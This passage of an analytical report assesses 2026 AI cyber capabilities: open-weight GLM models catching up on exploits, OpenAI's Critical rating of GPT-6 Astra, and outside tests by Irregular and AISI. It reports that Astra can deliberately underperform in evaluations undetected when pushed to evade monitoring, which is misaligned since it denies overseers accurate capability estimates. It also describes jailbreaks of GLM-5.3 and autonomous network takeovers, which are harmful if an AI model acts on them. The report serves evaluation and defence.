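The estimates in the last two rows differ by only two to three months, but they fall on either side of the April jump. If both count back from GLM-5.3's release in August, CAISI's four months leads to April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, and Epoch's six to seven months leads to January or February. CAISI's estimate would then imply that an open model had roughly matched the jump, and Epoch's that it hadn't.

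On exploits, the evidence favours CAISI. In the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. AsiaOne reported that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score of 54.4% is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, though the set-ups may differ. Japan's AI Safety Institute agreed with Z.ai's claim, finding GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

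By August, GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with the April models at exploiting known flaws, but there is much less reason to think it had caught up at running an attack from start to finish. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular also found that the model reproduced code from memory after being told not to. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, so memory could have raised the model's scores there as well.

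### What a company's rating still controls

A company's rating applies only to its own releases. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, which determined what its customers could do with the model but had no effect on what Z.ai published in June.

This doesn't prove that a model at the High threshold was freely available by then. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks, but it was weaker at long attacks, and OpenAI's decision depended on its cyber range. OpenAI might well have rated GLM-5.2 below High. GLM-5.3 is a stronger candidate, because a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

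Safeguards tests also have a different meaning for these models, because even a perfect result would only cover people who leave the weights unchanged. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused on ten exploit-development tasks that had no malicious framing. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic is a competitor and chose the techniques, but Irregular also saw no refusals on its offensive tasks.

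The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A company's restrictions on a model might still slow the spread of its abilities to other developers' models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities extracted from American ones. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, might explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. If so, withholding a model from the public also prevents imitators from training on its outputs. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement at exploits suggests that this wouldn't delay them for long.

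### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

AISI says the lag gives defenders who have the best closed models time to prepare. Project Glasswing is the main attempt to use that time. Fasano and colleagues credit it with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months to catch up, but it judged that a downloadable equivalent arrived in less than five months.

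Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November. A hospital outside Glasswing benefited from the head start only after a supplier fixed software it used and the hospital installed the update.

The strongest argument against restricting open models is that defenders need them too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails kept leading US models from helping, Axios reported. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web quoted a critic, Papadatos, who called this overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both points seem right, but Delangue's applies mainly to organizations with the staff to use such tools.

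Attackers may not need a frontier model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single difficult task, and that a private AI agent could help with many ordinary ones. On that view, the period that matters began when a good enough model became free to run without anyone monitoring its use. Criminals were already using cheap open models in the attacks that Britain's NCSC described in November.

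The price differences strengthen Saxe's argument. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far on average, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

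## GPT-6 Astra: a Critical rating and two outside tests

OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold less than four weeks after it began to suspect so. It released the model two days after announcing the rating. The contractor Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI, found it far better at attacking real systems than an OpenAI model from July, but saw no success against "fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI supported the rating and reported that Astra had taken over the hardest simulated company network the institute had built.

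A model can be rated Critical for meeting either half of the definition. Most of OpenAI's published evidence is about one half, zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, while AISI's is about the other, new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

### From suspicion to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had made this decision the previous night, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the past few days, but it published no scores or other evidence for outsiders to examine. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

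Until then, OpenAI had rated no model above High. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved a model rated High, not Astra. The breach shows that a model below Critical can still break into a real company. It doesn't show that the rating was too low, because High already covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that further testing had convinced it that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of Astra's development over the preceding weeks. It had also held back some large training runs for later versions since the Hugging Face breach, and restarted one of them on 28 August. OpenAI said the new security requirements were in place by then. If so, it followed its framework's rule against developing a Critical model before adequate safeguards are in place, but outsiders can't check this because the full Safeguards Report is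 internal.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and planned to extend access within days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, with defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. The version for ordinary customers refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model. The filters and monitors around the model would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

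Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview without giving it a formal rating. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, but judged the safeguards sufficient and put the model on sale almost immediately.

### New tests for a new threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no results for two of the tests behind the company's earlier High ratings, the capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, which OpenAI had retired because they were saturated. OpenAI also retired VulnLMP, the search for exploits in hardened software that it had used in April to rule out a Critical rating for GPT-5.5. It replaced these tests with four public benchmarks, two internal ones, and trials under expert supervision.

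Saturated tests need replacing, but replacing them makes it harder to compare models. OpenAI did not report a VulnLMP result for Astra, so nobody can compare it with GPT-5.5 on that test. OpenAI also didn't say what score on any of the new cyber tests would indicate Critical capability, although it set provisional scores of this kind for several biology tests in the same card. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence of how much Astra had improved than of whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

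Astra's most striking but least reliable score is its 100% on ExploitBench, which it got even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. A model gets full marks for a flaw if it manages to run code of its choice in at least one of five attempts. The best US models had averaged 76% in July.

OpenAI thinks Astra's score may be inflated because the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can build an exploit from a particular flaw.

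OpenAI therefore built another version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. It reported that Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, but it gave the scores only in a chart. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives Astra's score as 39.0% and treats the shortfall from 100% as a measure of how much recent flaws matter.

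Memorization probably explains much of that gap, but perhaps not all of it. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the two percentages may measure different things. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running code, while the original benchmark gives partial credit.

While working on the newer flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These discoveries are more directly relevant to the Critical definition than either score, because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody has published. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the maintainers.

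ExploitGym is a larger benchmark, with 869 known flaws and no credit for partial progress. noze puts Astra's score at 42.4%. Google later reported 54.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The set-ups may differ, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI may not be the only company with a model near this level.

Sandbox Bench, one of OpenAI's internal tests, comes closer to the Critical definition because all but one of the flaws it contains are zero-days. Its 22 targets are modelled on software that OpenAI uses in its own systems, and the model gets their source code. Astra broke into 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, but the targets are not clearly hardened. OpenAI describes them as a first layer of defence and says its security doesn't depend on them, because stronger barriers surround them.

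### The browser and operating-system trials

OpenAI's best evidence comes from two trials on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine, and asked it to find unknown flaws and use them to compromise each target. Astra had web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, other AI agents working under its direction.

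OpenAI's experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. These rules were stricter than those in VulnLMP, where people redirected some of GPT-5.5's runs.

Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer.

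On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's 1 September announcement describes an exploit that combined several flaws, while the system card describes several discoveries and an exploit that used one of them. Either would be a working zero-day exploit, so the rating doesn't depend on which account is right. Outsiders have only OpenAI's descriptions, because the company withheld the product names and details to protect users who may not have the fixes yet.

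GPT-5.5 had never completed an exploit in VulnLMP, so the improvement since April was large.

It is less clear that the trials satisfy the definition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened, critical systems. It seems reasonable to call browsers and operating systems critical, because hospitals, banks and power companies use them and an exploit for either could affect a great many organizations. But OpenAI reported trials on two targets, which isn't enough on a strict reading of "many". The zero-days in V8 and Sandbox Bench add to the count, though OpenAI didn't claim that each of those was in a hardened, critical system.

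Astra also had the source code, which an attacker wouldn't have for much industrial and medical software. Lacking the source code may hinder attackers less than it used to. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra fully solved 99.2% of 262 tasks with four attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The programs are private, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

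### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular's main test of Astra was FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. For each challenge, Irregular sets a security goal it can verify, but doesn't plant a flaw or prepare a route to the goal. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table gives the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

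| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, and the first three were poor predictors of how the models performed. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

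Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges looks more meaningful. If they had been no harder than the hard ones, Astra would have failed all seven only about 3% of the time (0.61⁷ ≈ 0.03). But with only seven challenges, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 0 to about 35%, so Astra might still be able to solve a fair number of similar challenges.

Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let it run code on the server behind a widely used open-source database. Not all of the 86 successes involved zero-days, because a model could solve some challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

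Astra also did well at attacks with many stages. On CyScenarioBench, it solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI models' scores on Irregular's evasion challenges, which test whether a model can avoid detection, have hardly changed. Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, about the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking and every later OpenAI model for which Irregular's score is public. Over the same period, OpenAI's models went from failing at long attacks to completing most of them. If the evasion challenges are a fair measure, a security team watching the network is about as likely to notice Astra as it was to notice much weaker models.

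Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI used Irregular's results as part of the evidence for the rating, so the finding that Astra had improved is only weak independent support. The finding about hardened targets is more credible because it doesn't help the case of Irregular's client, OpenAI, which included it in the system card.

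Astra's failures in tests might also understate what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring. This could weaken conclusions about what a model can't do, including Irregular's, but not the case for a Critical rating, because a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming.

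### Whether "hardened" means the same thing to both

OpenAI reported successful attacks on hardened software, and Irregular reported none on fully hardened targets. Neither has published a definition of these terms. The table compares what they disclosed about these targets.

| Test | Target | Known limits on its protection | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, browser, first attempt | Widely used browser | Some of the public version's protections missing | Working exploit after 29 hours |
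| OpenAI, browser, second attempt | Official stable release | None disclosed | Working exploit after 12 more hours |
| OpenAI, operating system | Kernel in a hardened configuration | Astra started with an ordinary user's access | Full control within 12 hours |
| Irregular, browser | JavaScript engine of a common browser | Sandbox switched off | Control of the affected process only |
| Irregular, Elite challenges | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None of seven solved |

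The browser results are the easiest to compare. In Irregular's challenge, Astra took over part of a browser whose sandbox was switched off. Irregular noted that a complete attack would normally also require escaping the sandbox. OpenAI reported that Astra escaped the sandbox in a publicly released browser.

Resources might explain the difference. OpenAI gave Astra 41 hours on the browser, along with web access and dozens of subagents. Irregular gave it no public internet access and, with 226 challenges to run, may have devoted far fewer resources to each. Irregular may also reserve "fully hardened" for systems with stronger protection than an up-to-date browser on an ordinary computer.

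Irregular's finding is consistent with the rating, because the Critical definition uses the word "hardened", not "fully hardened". But the finding means that an organization with very strong defences can learn less from the rating. OpenAI told the public that Astra can develop exploits across "many well-protected systems". That fits Irregular's results only if "well-protected" is a lower standard than Irregular's "fully hardened".

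OpenAI's case on the zero-day condition is plausible but depends heavily on two trials that nobody outside the company can yet examine. The case would be much stronger if the maintainers of the browser and the operating system confirmed the flaws and their severity.

OpenAI published less evidence on the other condition, carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish. None of its six automated tests used a cyber range. CyScenarioBench tests long attacks, but neither OpenAI nor Irregular said that Astra had devised new strategies in it. AISI's results supplied the missing evidence in December.

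### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack.

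*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, covers three models, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. Unlike The Last Ones, AISI's earlier range, Zero Energy contained no attack route planted by its designers. According to the report, the purpose was to test whether models can find and use an attack path by themselves in a network whose designers had already analysed the likely threats.

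Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave it that goal and no further instructions. The models had no internet access.

One of the three, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it on 17 November and also rated it Critical, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version.

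| Model | OpenAI's rating | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. News reports, including Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, concentrated on that run, although the median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9 also objected to reports that contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the network, since building a network and breaking into it are different tasks.

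AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour matters for the rating because the Critical definition requires "novel strategies", and running standard tools in a sensible order would not meet it.

The results match OpenAI's ratings, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, failed and the two models rated Critical succeeded. This gives some support to OpenAI's judgment, but three models are too few to show that the range separates High from Critical capability at the same point as OpenAI's framework. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

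### How much twelve successes in twelve runs prove

A perfect record in twelve runs doesn't mean that a model will always succeed. When every attempt succeeds, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to:

n / (n + z²)

With n = 12 and z = 1.96, the lower end of the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is 12 / 15.84, or about 76%, and the upper end is 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the lower end is about 74%. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in twelve runs in a row about 4% of the time.

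So the success counts can't show which version of Astra is more reliable. Run times and costs are better evidence of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor's and cost about 40% as much.

The uncertainty makes little difference to the danger. At a success rate of 76%, an attacker who could try twice would get in about 94% of the time, and two median runs would cost under $350. The interval covers only repeated runs on this one network, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed against other companies' networks, which could be much harder or easier to attack.

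### What Zero Energy left out

The largest gap is the lack of active defenders. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. A 15-hour run would give a company's security team time to notice something and disconnect the machines involved. Irregular's flat evasion scores suggest that active defenders could make a large difference.

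RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of AI attacks need active defenders, because models may soon saturate ranges without them. Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones, yet the Astra models saturated it the first time AISI used it. Models might soon saturate an even harder network too if it has no defenders.

The models also had an advantage that AISI hadn't intended, because a configuration error let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They had no login, but AISI described the starting point as equivalent to "assumed compromise", in which an intruder already has a foothold. Security teams often plan for this situation, since one employee's mistake can let an attacker in. The result is evidence of what Astra can do inside a network, but it doesn't show that Astra could have entered this one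 from outside.

The error weakens the evidence for the "end-to-end" part of the Critical definition because it may have removed the first stage of the attack. Irregular's tests suggest that Astra could sometimes manage that stage, since it found ways to take over real database servers accessible over a network. But nobody has published a test in which Astra completed both the first stage and the rest of the attack against the same hardened organization. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

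Some protections were also missing or out of date. AISI had switched off one group of Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A well-run company would probably have installed newer updates by then. Zorz reported that AISI itself disclosed these limits and the test's narrow goal, which didn't require the models to steal data, do damage or stay in the network.

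The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services, ordinary users or old, forgotten machines. These differences may have helped or hindered the models, because a small network is easier to explore but a large, untidy one usually offers more ways in.

Because the safeguards were off, the results don't show what ordinary customers could do. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI told The Guardian it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. These measures are relevant to whether the release was safe, but not to the rating.

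Other limits of the testing mean that the results may understate Astra's ability. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better supporting software, a larger budget or human direction might improve the model's performance. It also did not measure how much Astra could help a skilled attacker, who could supply some of the judgment about staying hidden that the model seems to lack.

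### Support for the rating and the NCSC's response

AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. It judged that the models could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. AISI's wording is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, and government testers rarely relate their results to a company's threshold so directly.

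AISI's agreement with OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence than Irregular's because AISI is publicly funded and published three months after OpenAI announced the rating. The September system card lists only Irregular as an outside tester of the model's cyber capability.

The agreement is less informative for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI finished testing that model four days before OpenAI released it with a Critical rating, so OpenAI could have known the result. But OpenAI had already rated a weaker model Critical, and there was little doubt it would give this one the same rating.

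SpecterOps, one of AISI's partners, announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would offer customers security testing that used OpenAI's cyber models (SpecterOps, 2026). SpecterOps could therefore benefit if those models look powerful. This is probably a minor concern, since AISI ran the tests and the NCSC helped to review the design, but it's a reason to test another developer's models on the same range.

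AISI's conclusion still depends on accepting Zero Energy as a hardened target. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and had no deliberate weaknesses, so it was much closer to a hardened target than any earlier AISI range. A fully updated network monitored by staff would be harder to attack. OpenAI doesn't specify in its definition which of these it means by "hardened". If a network like Zero Energy counts, AISI's evidence supports the Critical rating well, despite the missing first stage. If the target must be fully updated and monitored, neither OpenAI nor the outside testers have shown that Astra meets the condition for whole attacks.

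In response to the tests, Peter Haigh of the NCSC described "a major step change" in AI's ability to attack computers. Constantin and Zorz both reported that the agency wanted organizations to reassess their risks and their ability to withstand an attack. The response is a useful sign of how seriously security specialists took the result, particularly because the agency knew how well Zero Energy was protected. It isn't a second opinion on the rating, though, because the NCSC wasn't judging Astra against OpenAI's threshold.

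A week earlier, the agency had judged that standard security practices could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, many of which used cheap models. Zero Energy used many of those practices, but the Astra models took it over in every completed run. An organization facing a model like Astra running without its safeguards would probably also need people or systems that can detect an intruder and respond within hours. AISI has not yet tested how well that works.
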